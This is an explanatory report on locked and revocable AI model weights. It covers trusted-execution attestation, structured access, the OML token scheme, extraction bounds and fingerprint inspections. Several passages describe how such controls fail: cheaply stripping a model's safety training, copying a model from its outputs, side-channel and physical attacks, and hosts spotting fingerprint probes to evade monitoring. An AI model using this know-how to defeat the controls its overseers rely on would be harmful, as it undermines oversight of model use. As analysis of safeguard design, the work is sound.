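# Whether locked or revocable model weights keep any benefits of open release

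## What open release gives, and what a lock takes away

Locked weights are the trained parameters of an AI model, delivered to a user's own hardware with technical limits on reading, changing, running or keeping them. A locked release falls between selling online access to a model kept on the owner's servers and publishing the model for anyone to download. The user has the model on their own hardware, as with a download, but the owner keeps some of the control that a server gives. Locked weights are revocable if the owner can later make them unusable by refusing a key, a permission or a renewal.

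A model's weights are the numbers, or parameters, that training produces and the model uses to turn inputs into outputs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, mostly by multiplying the user's input, converted to numbers, by the weights. Fine-tuning is further training that changes or adds to the weights to change how the model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write notes in the format its doctors use.

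Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but anyone with the weights in readable form and large enough machines can run, study and change the model without the developer's help. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download in that form, whatever its licence terms. "Open source" usually means something stricter. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama models also have restrictive licences.

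### Five properties of open models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) is the standard account of how open models differ from closed ones. It lists five distinctive properties.

1. Broader access. The weights are widely available, although running them may still take expertise and expensive computers.
2. Greater customisability. Users can fine-tune the model, prune parts of it away, or quantise it, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that they fit on smaller machines. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but on narrower terms and at higher cost.
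3. Local adaptation and inference. Users can adapt and run the model on their own hardware and need not send data to the developer, which matters in fields such as healthcare and finance.
4. No way to rescind access. A developer can ask websites to stop distributing the weights, but existing copies go on working and users can pass them on.
5. No way to monitor or moderate use. By default the developer does not observe what anyone does with the model.

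A developer that releases a model's weights openly can no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use, which benefits users. Researchers who depend on a particular model need not fear that its developer will retire it. Kapoor and colleagues note that closed developers have made published results harder to reproduce by retiring models.

The same paper derives the wider benefits of openness from these properties. Other developers can decide for themselves what an open model may do, whereas the company that controls a closed model makes that decision alone. Outside researchers, auditors and journalists can examine an open model. Application builders can adapt it to neglected languages or to private data that they could never upload, and fewer products depend on the same system. Kapoor and colleagues add caveats, for instance that researchers also need the training data to study how a model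 acquired its biases.

Later lists are similar. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adds use in places without reliable internet and use by security teams that run models on their own infrastructure when responding to an attack.

Different benefits of open release depend on different properties. Keeping patient records inside a hospital requires only local inference, while some research on how a model works internally requires direct access to the weights. A lock that removes one property may therefore preserve many of the benefits that depend on others.

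### Why developers want a lock

On 27 July 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a statement on open weights. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that he was responding to the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and to a letter in which dozens of companies urged Washington not to restrict such models. Amodei wrote that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". A revocable release would change that last condition, though Amodei did not ask for locks. He opposed a ban, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and asked for mandatory safety testing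 of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a company that hosts its model can monitor use, limit how fast anyone queries it, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards and shut the model down. It loses all of these controls over any copy of the weights that someone downloads. The safeguards inside the model are weak protection by themselves. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

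Companies also have a commercial motive for locking weights, and commercial work has moved faster than work motivated by safety. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a design for running proprietary models on customers' premises. It is meant to let AI companies protect their models from copying while customers process data in places they control and pay predictable costs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI among its examples of companies using NVIDIA hardware to protect proprietary weights on business premises.

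The two motives require different locks. Under NVIDIA's design, the model's provider keeps exclusive control of the weights but does not see the customer's inputs or outputs. This prevents copying but does not restore the monitoring Amodei worries about losing. A developer who wanted that monitoring would have to build a more intrusive system.

### How a hardware lock works

Encrypting the weights is not enough, because a computer has to decrypt them to use them. Methods exist for computing on data without decrypting it, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference needs. So the decrypted weights must be somewhere on the customer's machine while the model runs, and the lock has to keep the machine's owner from getting at them.

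Locked weights are usually hidden in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's operating system is not supposed to read. The hardware also switches off the debugging tools engineers normally use to watch a program run. Today's AI models run mainly on graphics chips, so the protection has to cover those as well as the main processor.

In attestation, the companion technique, the hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result so that a remote party can check it. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes roughly this sequence. The provider encrypts the model and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The customer starts the approved software on approved hardware. A verifier sends a fresh random number, and the machine returns it with the signed evidence, so nobody can reuse an old response. If the evidence meets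 the provider's conditions, the key goes into the protected memory, where the software decrypts the weights and starts answering queries.

This arrangement blocks tampering as well as reading. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes a system with interactive login disabled, in which any change to the inference software changes the measurements that determine whether the key is released. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* makes clear that the customer, as the machine's operator, still controls only when it starts and whether it stays on.

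The key holder is the party that must consent before a machine can decrypt or use the weights. It need not be remote. In NVIDIA's flow, the key store is on the customer's own site and releases keys under conditions the provider wrote. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so ordinary attestation only controls whether a model may start. An owner who wants to control each use, or set an end date, has to add another mechanism.

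### Four powers a lock can remove

Someone who downloads open weights can read them, change them, run them without anyone's permission, and keep them for good. "Locked" can mean several things, depending on which of these powers the lock removes.

Being able to read a model's weights and being able to keep using the model are separate benefits. Suppose two clinics each obtain a model. The first buys a copy tied to a single computer, along the lines proposed in *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026). The seller's server checks the computer's attestation and issues a decryption key that only that machine's protected hardware can open, so a copy of the file can't be decrypted on another computer. The licence as described has no expiry date, so the clinic can use the model for as long as the computer works, but it can't read the weights. The second clinic receives ordinary, readable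 files under a one-year contract. Its engineers can inspect and alter everything, but the clinic must delete the model when the year is up.

The second clinic's limit is legal, so the files will still work the day after the contract ends. Kapoor and colleagues observe that restrictions on the use of released weights are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. Anyone who can read ordinary weights can copy them, and anyone with a copy also has the other three powers. Most technical locks therefore start by preventing users from reading the weights.

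Users can also have other powers over a model separately. Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can change a model but cannot read its weights. *TaylorMLP*, a scheme described in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025), is meant to let users run a model exactly from published numbers that obscure the original weights. Work on "model keying" restricts use instead. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a restriction built into the model itself, so that an unauthorised user gets outputs no better than random guesses, even when running the model outside protected hardware.

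Preventing people from changing a model's weights while still letting them read the weights has proved difficult. Developers have tried to train models to resist harmful modification, but Bengio and colleagues report that people can still disable the safeguards by retraining the model on harmful examples.

### Three designs between a hosted service and an open download

Three designs cover most of the range of possible locks. The first is per-query authorisation, where each use of the model needs new permission from the owner. *OML* (2024) proposes a version of this that lets owners distribute their models and still charge for use. The model gives useful outputs only when the user presents a valid cryptographic permission, which the user might get by buying access tokens. The owner can shut the model off immediately by refusing to issue more permissions.

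A renewable lease lets the model run freely for a set period, then stops it unless the owner renews. The closest detailed proposals are for chips, not models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that act as temporary passwords, each unlocking a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that such licensing can work on machines with no internet connection. A model lease could use the same idea, with the licence attached to the decryption key. The user's experience would then depend mostly on the length of the lease, which could range from an hour, which is close to per-query authorisation, to ten years, which is close to a sale.

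A sealed offline copy runs on protected hardware with no connection to the owner. NVIDIA's design could come close to this if the key store is on the customer's site and nothing there needs to contact the provider. The owner keeps the weights secret and knows how many copies exist and who received them, but can no longer withdraw or monitor the copies.

At one end of the range is the hosted service, the standard case of what the researcher Toby Shevlane named structured access. The open download is at the other end. In their plain forms the five arrangements leave the user with these powers:

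| Arrangement | Read | Change | Run without fresh permission | Keep for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | No | Only with tools the host offers | No | No |
| Per-query authorisation | No | Only with tools the owner offers | No | No |
| Renewable lease | No | Only with tools the owner offers | Yes, until the lease ends | No |
| Sealed offline copy | No | Only with tools supplied at delivery | Yes | Yes, while the hardware lasts |
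| Open download | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Per-query authorisation gives the user no more of these four powers than a hosted service does. The two differ in where the computation happens, and so in where the user's data has to go. That difference is why some users want a model on their premises, but it doesn't matter to others.

### When a lock fails

Locks of this kind can fail. *Security Model*, the AI company Cohere's account of the protections around its own confidential service, lists two risks that the design does not fully eliminate: attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and attacks by someone with deep physical access to the hardware. The second is a particular problem for a locked release, because the machine is in the customer's building and the customer may be the attacker. Locks can also fail because of weaknesses outside the protected hardware. Pattern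 Labs and Anthropic give the example of an insecure backup of the weights.

If a lock fails, the damage is permanent. Someone who extracts the weights once has an ordinary file that works anywhere, and refusing to renew a lease then affects only the customers still using locked copies. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Once an unlocked copy spreads, the developer cannot reverse that either, even though nobody decided to release it. Weights can easily escape a developer's control. Meta restricted access to the weights of its first LLaMA model in early 2023, but they soon became publicly available.

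Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, no theft of a model's weights had been confirmed and publicly documented, but that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A customer's server room is probably no harder to break into than a data centre, and a widely sold locked model would sit in many server rooms. If a model is too dangerous for anyone to hold an open copy, the risk of theft is a serious objection to shipping it at all, however good the lock is.

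From here on, this report covers which benefits of open release users would keep if a lock lasted. How long a given lock will last is a separate question for security engineers.

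## The case that locked weights are structured access

Structured access lets people use a model through controlled interactions that stop them from altering or reproducing it. Toby Shevlane, of the University of Oxford, set out the idea in *Structured Access* (2022). His main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI's approved customers could query over the internet but could not download.

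Shevlane's idea of structured access extends beyond hosted models. He compares AI developers with laboratories that print DNA to order, a service that could help someone make a bioweapon. A laboratory can screen each order, or manufacturers can build locks into the printing machines they sell. A hosted model is like the laboratory, and a locked model on the customer's premises is like the machine. On this view, a locked release is a kind of structured access, though Shevlane thought it less secure than hosting.

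### The model as information and as a tool

A model's weights are information stored in a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on. On a suitable computer, they are also a tool that can, for instance, finish an essay or sort social media posts by political category. Open release gives people both the information and the tool. Shevlane proposes that developers keep the information and let people use the tool only in certain ways.

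Structured access takes two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Some are part of the software, such as a filter on the model's outputs, and others are procedures. A developer that doesn't want its model to give medical diagnoses can turn away customers who plan to use it that way, without having to remove medical text from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by changing the model or building their own version of it.

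At the time, AI researchers were mostly debating which parts of their work to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane thought this selective disclosure suited facts, such as medical records, better than know-how, because the same know-how serves good and bad purposes. Users either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it however they like.

He gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. The researchers worried that it would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online could run the whole chatbot.

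Locked weights seem to avoid this problem. The customer has the whole model and can use it, but learns little about how to rebuild or change it.

### Shevlane on models that run on users' hardware

Most of the elements of today's locks were already in Shevlane's chapter. He suggested that developers could require a licence key to run a local model, and that a time-limited licence would let them revoke access. He also listed three technical ways to protect a model from modification and copying:

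- **Obfuscation.** The developer trains a smaller, simpler model on the original's outputs and releases that instead. This conceals the original's structure, and the smaller model is harder to fine-tune.
- **Resistance to fine-tuning.** The developer adds extra weights that make no difference to the model's performance until someone modifies them, at which point its behaviour changes drastically.
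- **Encryption.** The developer trains the model to perform well only when it receives a secret key, which trusted hardware can store.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* describes using protected hardware to tie a model's licence to one device, which is novel as far as its authors know. Shevlane's list included something close to this four years earlier.

Shevlane nonetheless called structured access on users' machines an "uphill struggle", because it is harder to control what people do with software on their own computers. Licence keys are probably less secure than a login to a hosted service. The developer cannot monitor how customers use a local copy, and will find it hard to withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. A company that hosts its model can do both, so he concluded that the cloud was better for structured access, and that developers should rely on local copies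 where the cloud won't work, such as in a self-driving car that can't count on an internet connection.

The hardware has improved since 2022. In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for locking weights to approved machines. Earlier protections of this kind mostly shielded customers' data, but OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says in Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) that this one "protects the model from the customer". Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. As in NVIDIA's design, only software the provider has approved can get the key. The software must renew its authorisation at set intervals, or stop answering queries and wipe the key. The arrangement works like a renewable lease, though the specification is still a draft.

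The standard partly addresses Shevlane's worry about use controls. A provider that chooses the software could require a version that filters outputs or limits the number of queries, and the customer would lose the key if they removed those features.

Locking the weights does not make them as safe in a customer's building as in the developer's own. OPAQUE tested the key exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, but Pogorelec notes that the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. She adds that the system can't distinguish a genuine hardware key from one that an attacker has already extracted. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests special hardware for guarding weights in places where trusted execution environments are not secure enough, such as national security sites. Protecting weights on a customer's premises is still difficult, but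 less so than when Shevlane wrote.

### The argument in steps

The case against treating a locked release as a version of open release runs as follows.

1. Structured access lets people use a model without the power to alter or reproduce it.
2. Locked weights let people use a model without the power to alter or reproduce it.
3. Locked weights are therefore structured access, on the user's hardware instead of the owner's.
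4. The benefits of open release that depend on altering or reproducing the model are therefore lost.

The definition in step 1 omits Shevlane's requirement that structured access prevent harmful use. For him, the controls on modification exist to protect the controls on use. If a company locked its weights only to stop piracy and didn't care what customers did with the model, that would be copy protection, and calling it structured access would stretch his meaning. The difference is small in practice, because most commercial models have some safety training and a lock stops customers from removing it.

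Step 2 makes too strong a claim about alteration. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* says that customers who adapt a model to a new subject often break any lock built into it, which gives attackers full use of the model. The paper proposes a lock that survives adaptation. If it works, an owner could let customers adapt a model and still control who runs it. Shevlane also expected hosted services to allow some modifications after vetting them. So a lock only has to remove the ability to alter a model without permission.

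Locks also protect less against reproduction than step 2 implies. Someone can imitate a model without seeing its weights by training a new model on its answers. A company that hosts its model can make this harder by limiting queries. A user with a sealed offline copy can collect answers as fast as the machine produces them, unless the software has a built-in limit, and the owner will not find out.

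Step 3 still holds despite these corrections, because most locked releases let people use a model but not change it freely, and Shevlane himself described such arrangements as structured access.

Step 4 doesn't follow as easily, because a user who can't do something alone may still be able to do it with the owner's help. Shevlane thought hosted services could recover some of the benefits of open source by offering fine-tuning and by letting outside researchers send in tools for the developer to run on the model. The owner of a locked model could do the same. Users would certainly lose the ability to do these things without asking. A hospital that wants its notes in a different format may hardly notice that loss, but a researcher whose findings could embarrass the owner probably would.

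### Whether it matters where the model runs

The steps compare what users can do to a model but leave out the owner's power over users. When a model runs on the user's own machine, the owner need not see the user's prompts and may be unable to change the model without the user noticing. Someone who cares mainly about those two things could accept every step and still think a locked release is much closer to open weights than to a hosted service.

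The objection is weaker on privacy, because a hosted service can also be private. Prompts to a hosted model normally sit unencrypted in the server's memory while the model processes them. Cohere says its Model Vault service fixes this, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see customers' data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish the software that runs the service, so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak anything. If this works, customers can use a model privately without running it on their own computers.

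Running a model locally doesn't guarantee privacy either. In a locked release, the owner approves the software that handles every prompt. Siddique warns that attestation shows which program is running but not that the program is safe, so an approved program could still contain a function for exporting data. He is concerned about software that leaks the weights, but the same software could leak a customer's prompts. The surest defence is to disconnect the machine, which a sealed offline copy allows permanently and a lease may allow between renewals.

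If the owner must authorise every query, users cannot run the model offline. Under *OML*, the owner receives a mathematical transformation of the prompt, which can hide its contents, but the owner would still learn how often someone uses the model. To refuse dangerous requests, the owner would have to read the prompts, which would remove the privacy advantage.

Local copies protect customers from unannounced changes better than hosted models do. The owner of a hosted model can replace it overnight, but to change a local copy, the owner has to get new files onto a machine the customer runs. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, a signed document identifies the exact weights both sides agreed to, so a different model wouldn't match it.

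The owner of a leased model can also impose changes by refusing to renew the lease until the customer accepts a new version. The customer would know about the change but might have no real choice. Some lawyers want a similar power for open-source AI. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), in *On the modification and revocation of open source licences*, note that people have historically treated open-source commitments as irrevocable. They propose rights that would let contributors make users update a model, accept new restrictions or stop using it.

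The objection is therefore strongest for a sealed offline copy, which can prevent the owner from reading prompts or interfering with the model. A lease can protect prompts, but it protects users from unwanted changes only until the next renewal. Per-query authorisation protects prompts only if the owner agrees to approve requests without reading them.

A sealed copy is still structured access, since its user can't freely alter or reproduce the model. Shevlane counts the owner's inability to monitor a local model as a defect, but for a hospital it may be the main reason to buy one.

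### What the label settles

Researchers have long tried to replace the choice between "open" and "closed" with something finer. The best-known attempt is by Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, who arranges releases in six levels:

1. Fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system.
2. Gradual or staged release.
3. Hosted access, usually through a simple website or app.
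4. Cloud-based or API access, where other people's software can send requests to the model.
5. Downloadable, where users can get the model but not every component, such as the training data.
6. Fully open, where every component is available.

Solaiman links API access with structured access, because the developer can track what researchers do and the researchers are unlikely to produce a modified version of the model. Downloadable models allow better research but give the developer less control. A locked release fits neither category, because users download the model but the developer keeps much of the control an API provides. Solaiman also considers restrictions on who may download a model unreliable, because an approved user could send the weights to someone else, a problem that a working lock would solve.

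Other researchers doubt that a single scale can describe access. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warn that the term "spectrum" can suggest that a model becomes steadily more useful as access widens. They would ask which groups get which kinds of access to which parts of a model. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that people also need the resources and skills to use what a developer releases. For example, a clinic without the right protected hardware can't use a locked model, even if the terms of access are generous.

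Writers also label similar hardware controls differently. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues for combining open weights with hardware safeguards, including attestation and trusted execution environments. He presents this as a way to make openness safer, whereas Shevlane discussed keys on trusted hardware as a way to avoid open release. But Gomes defines open-weight models as ones that other people can download, run and adapt, so a locked model that its users could not adapt would not be open-weight by his definition either.

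Classifying locked weights as structured access matters where the law favours open models. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act is more lenient towards models whose weights, architecture and data-usage information are publicly available. A developer might publish an encrypted file, describe the model as open and ask for the same treatment. Regulators would have good reason to refuse, because nobody could examine the weights.

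In other cases, users can infer from the label "structured access" that the owner keeps some control over the model, but not whether they can use it offline, who can fine-tune it, or whether the owner can switch it off.

### Freedom and power

Critics often complain that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, which decide who may use a model and for what. Shevlane replies that open release doesn't distribute that power either. Drawing on a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, he argues that open release gives each user the freedom to use the technology as they like, but no power over how other people use it. For example, everyone in a town could download a face-recognition model without gaining any say in whether the police used it.

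Shevlane points out that "democratising" AI can mean letting many people use it or letting them decide together how it is used. Open release lets many people use it but can undermine collective decisions, because a community can't easily enforce its rules on copies it doesn't control. He proposes keeping structured access and putting decisions about it under governments or independent bodies.

He also doubts that wide availability mainly helps the weak. Handcuffs are easy to get, but they mostly help the police, who have the legal authority to arrest people. Similarly, an employee can't simply start using an AI surveillance system on their boss. Structured access might even protect people from the powerful by denying a model to a government that wants it for political repression.

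The best answer to Shevlane is that a freedom nobody can withdraw itself protects people against power. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* explains, in Hohfeld's scheme one person has a power over another if they can change the other's rights or duties. If they can't, the other person has an immunity. People who download open weights have something like an immunity against the developer. The match is loose because Hohfeld was describing rights and duties, and a developer might still have the legal right to end a licence. But the files would still work, and Shevlane is concerned with the power that developers have in practice.

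Republican political theory explains why this protection might matter even if the developer never interferes. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) summarises the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. A slave whose kindly master leaves him alone is still unfree, and will probably take care not to annoy the master. For Pettit, freedom requires open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door". Hamilton applies the theory to advertising and social media algorithms, but it also fits revocable weights well. A newspaper that depended on a leased model might soften its reporting on the model's owner even if the owner never threatened it. Grogan (2026) makes a related argument in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, that governments should hold weights no supplier can withdraw.

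Shevlane is right that open release gives users no say over how others use the model, but he doesn't show that security against the developer is worthless. That security protects only the people who hold the model, though, not the people they use it on. A dissident under surveillance, for example, might prefer that the developer could switch the system off.

The republican objection applies to a power to revoke access only when that power is unaccountable. An owner that could withdraw a model only under published rules, with an appeal to an independent body, would dominate its customers much less. Shevlane proposed something close to this. Much would depend on whether the independent body could make the owner restore access, and how quickly.

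An irrevocable freedom also doesn't require readable weights. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes Taalas chips that have a single model permanently built into the silicon. A customer who owns one can't alter the model, and the model's developer can't change it remotely. A sealed offline copy with no expiry date offers similar security for as long as the hardware works. The argument about power is therefore a reason to reject per-query authorisation and short leases, but not every lock.

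## The case that owner-controlled local models keep most of what users want

A hospital that wants to run a model on its own premises usually wants to keep patients' records in the building and to have its doctors use the same model in June that it tested in March. It may have no staff who could do anything useful with the raw weights. On the middle view in this debate, locking the weights takes away powers that such users rarely exercise and leaves them most of what they wanted from an open model.

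*OML* makes this case in detail. Zerui Cheng of Princeton University wrote it with colleagues at Princeton, the Sentient Foundation, the University of Washington and the University of Illinois. The project started in September 2024 as a white paper for Sentient, a startup that combines AI with cryptocurrency technology. OML stands for Open-access, Monetizable and Loyal, the three properties the team wants a distributed model to have.

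Many companies that once published their models have moved to hosted services as the models became more valuable. Open weights free users from depending on a host but give the owner no reliable way to earn money from use, so Cheng and colleagues expect too few people to build good models for release. If a lock let owners charge for use, users might be able to run models on their own machines that would otherwise stay on the owners' servers.

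There is some evidence of demand for locked models that run locally. Pogorelec reports that customers are asking AI labs to supply increasingly valuable models for infrastructure the customers control, including clouds kept within one country's jurisdiction. For these customers, the realistic alternative to a locked model is a hosted one. The argument doesn't work for a model that its developer would otherwise have released openly, because the lock would then only remove benefits.

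### The three properties

*Open-access* means anyone can obtain the model and run it locally. In slides for a talk on *OML*, Cheng stresses that this differs from "open-weight". The paper compares an OML model to a compiled program, which people can run without seeing how it works inside. The file also stays the same after the owner distributes it.

*Monetizable* means the owner can charge for each use. A company that sells readable weights can charge only once, because the buyer can then run the model without limit.

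*Loyal* means the model works properly only if the owner has approved the use beforehand. An owner could instead collect payment afterwards by catching people who use the model without approval, but Cheng argues that this is not enough for high-risk uses, where money can't make up for the harm.

Cheng's slides also list fine-tuning as a benefit of openness. The formal definition covers only running the model, and building a locked model that customers can still fine-tune is a separate problem.

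### A model that needs a token for every prompt

An ordinary model *M* takes an input *x* and returns an answer, *M(x)*. The OML version takes two things, the input and a permission token. Using it involves three steps:

1. The user's computer applies a fixed transformation to the prompt and sends the result to the owner.
2. If the owner approves, the owner uses a secret key to produce a token for that prompt and sends it back.
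3. The user runs the model locally on the prompt and the token together.

Each token works for one prompt only, so nobody can buy a single token and use it for everything. An ideal scheme meets three conditions:

- Fidelity: with a valid token, the answer differs from the original model's answer by at most a small amount, ε_utility.
- Protection: with an invalid token, the answer differs by more than a larger amount, ε_robust.
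- Overhead: running the model costs at most (1 + ε_overhead) times as much as running the original. If ε_overhead is 0.2, for example, users need up to 20% more computing.

Cheng and colleagues also require the scheme to withstand an attacker who can read and modify everything in the distributed file and has obtained a certain number of valid tokens. The attacker must not be able to build a working copy that needs no tokens, or to forge a token for a new prompt.

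The obvious design is a wrapper, a short piece of code that checks the token and then either runs the model or refuses. This satisfies all three conditions as long as users leave the code alone, but they have the whole program, including the original model, and can simply delete the check.

The team proposes building the check into the model's calculations, so that removing it ruins the model. One example modifies ReLU, a common neural network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the token is invalid, the modified version instead replaces every number below one with one, which corrupts the calculations that follow. An engineer who recognised the trick could change the operation back, so the team would also disguise the code.

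### What the theorems allow

*OML* includes three theorems about how secure any such scheme can be.

No scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited tokens. If the model accepts only a finite number of inputs, the attacker can try them all and write the answers in a table. Otherwise, the attacker can keep collecting answers and training a new model on them until it matches the original as closely as the attacker likes.

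The second theorem is more encouraging. It shows that a secure OML scheme exists if indistinguishability obfuscation works for the type of model in question and nobody can forge the owner's signatures. This kind of obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled copy came from.

The proof's forgery argument is straightforward, because anyone who gets a good answer without a real token must have forged a signature. The copying argument is less convincing, because it assumes that an equivalent version of the program exists from which nobody could remove the check, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The team also acknowledges that this kind of obfuscation has severe performance problems and does not recommend it for practical use.

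The third theorem puts a number on the danger described in the first. An attacker can train a good copy after collecting roughly this many authorised answers:

*N = C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²*

Here *d* measures the complexity of the family of models the attacker searches through, *ε* is the error the attacker will accept, *δ* is the chance the attack fails, and *C* is a constant. The theorem assumes that the original model belongs to that family and that the attacker can find the member that best fits the answers.

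Suppose *d* is 1,000,000, the error is 0.1 and the constant is 1. For a 99% chance of success, the logarithm adds only about 5, which is negligible. The attacker then needs 1,000,000 / 0.1², or about 100 million answers. An error of 0.01 would take 10 billion.

These numbers illustrate the formula and don't describe a real model. Error is measured as mean squared error on outputs between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.1 allows typical mistakes of about 0.3, and the copy would be crude.

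### Rationing answers

With these numbers, an owner would have to issue fewer than 100 million tokens to prevent copying. A hospital with 1,000 staff who each asked 100 questions a day would take 1,000 days to use that many. But customers can pool their answers, so the limit has to cover everyone who might cooperate in copying the model. A million users asking 100 questions each would reach it in a day.

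The owner could also try to make copying expensive. For one of their designs, Cheng and colleagues estimate an attacker's costs as the price per query times the number of queries, plus the cost of training the copy. At a tenth of a cent per answer, 100 million answers would cost $100,000, a tiny fraction of what it costs to develop a leading model. Leading models are probably far more complex than a *d* of 1,000,000 implies, which would raise the cost. But an attacker who started from an existing open model might need fewer answers.

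A model may also be unsafe below the theorem's limit. The theorem shows that one method of copying works above a certain number of answers, but other methods might work with fewer. An owner should treat the limit as a maximum and probably set the ration much lower.

The attacker in the third theorem uses only the model's answers and could attack a hosted model in the same way, so none of this counts against local models in particular. An owner who can count queries is no worse off in this respect with a locked local model than with a hosted one.

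### Ways to build the lock

*OML* compares several ways of putting the idea into practice, which differ greatly in cost and security:

| Construction | When control applies | Extra computing | Security depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Before each use | Almost none | Attackers failing to untangle the code |
| Protected hardware | Before each use | Moderate | The chip maker's design |
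| Homomorphic encryption | Before each use | 1,000 to 100,000 times | Well-studied mathematical problems |
| OML 1.0 fingerprints | After a breach | Almost none | Fear of being caught |

Obfuscation hides the token check in code that is deliberately hard to follow. It works on ordinary computers and adds little overhead, but the team expects a determined group of engineers to break it eventually, and a valuable model would attract such a group.

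Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The owner publishes encrypted weights, the user's computer uses them to produce an encrypted answer, and the owner decrypts it only if the user has permission. This is very secure, but an answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

It can also be bad for privacy. In the main version, the model owner decrypts the answers and could read them. In a version in the paper's appendix, users upload their prompts unencrypted, and the appendix suggests that the owner process them in protected hardware. A hospital that bought a local model to keep its records private would then depend on the owner's hardware to protect them.

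Protected hardware is the most promising option for large models. The system in NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* covers graphics chips as well as main processors, so Cheng and colleagues' view that the approach is impractical for large models is out of date. They held it because graphics chips with the necessary protection were not yet commercially available. The NVIDIA system's record of released keys leaves out prompts, responses and customer data.

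An owner could also combine the constructions by putting a small but essential part of the model in protected hardware and obfuscating the rest. A larger protected part makes the model harder to copy but slower to run.

TaylorMLP, the 2024 scheme for running a model from numbers that obscure its weights, needs neither tokens nor special hardware. It deliberately runs the model more slowly than the original to discourage large-scale unauthorised use. Researchers later found the scheme insecure. If it had been secure, it would have suited the middle position very well, because users could have kept a private copy permanently on their own computers.

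### Fingerprints and penalties

OML 1.0, which the team considers ready for use, drops the requirement that each use be approved in advance. The owner trains the model to give specific, unlikely replies to a set of secret prompts, called fingerprints. A company that wants to host the model signs a licence, pays a deposit and receives the weights. It agrees to report every use so that the owner can charge for it.

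Inspectors then send some of the secret prompts to the company's public service, as ordinary customers would. If the service gives the secret reply but the company has no record of reporting that query, the company has broken the licence and loses money from its deposit.

If a host fails to report a fraction *α* of its queries, the chance that *n* inspections all miss the cheating is (1 − *α*)^*n*. Fifty inspections catch a host that leaves out 10% of its queries about 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9^50). If the host leaves out only 1%, 50 inspections catch it about 40% of the time, and inspectors need roughly 460 for a 99% chance of catching it.

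The calculation assumes that hosts can't distinguish the secret prompts from ordinary ones. This is questionable, because a host has the weights and can experiment with them. In slides on *OML*, Cheng warns that hosts might spot fingerprints from unusual patterns in the model's outputs. Existing ways of proving ownership also reveal the fingerprints used, which the host can then block.

The owner therefore needs many fingerprints. The team put about 1,000 into a seven-billion-parameter model with little loss of accuracy, and later work reached 24,576 in a slightly larger one. When the team fine-tuned models containing up to about 2,000 fingerprints, at least half of the fingerprints typically survived.

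OML 1.0 leaves users with far more freedom than the ideal scheme. Hosts can read the weights, fine-tune them and keep running them whatever the owner decides. Cheng lists some of this freedom as a weakness, since the owner can't revoke access once a host has the model. Inspectors also can't test a model that someone uses only in private, so the owner would have to rely on a hospital that ran one internally to report its use.

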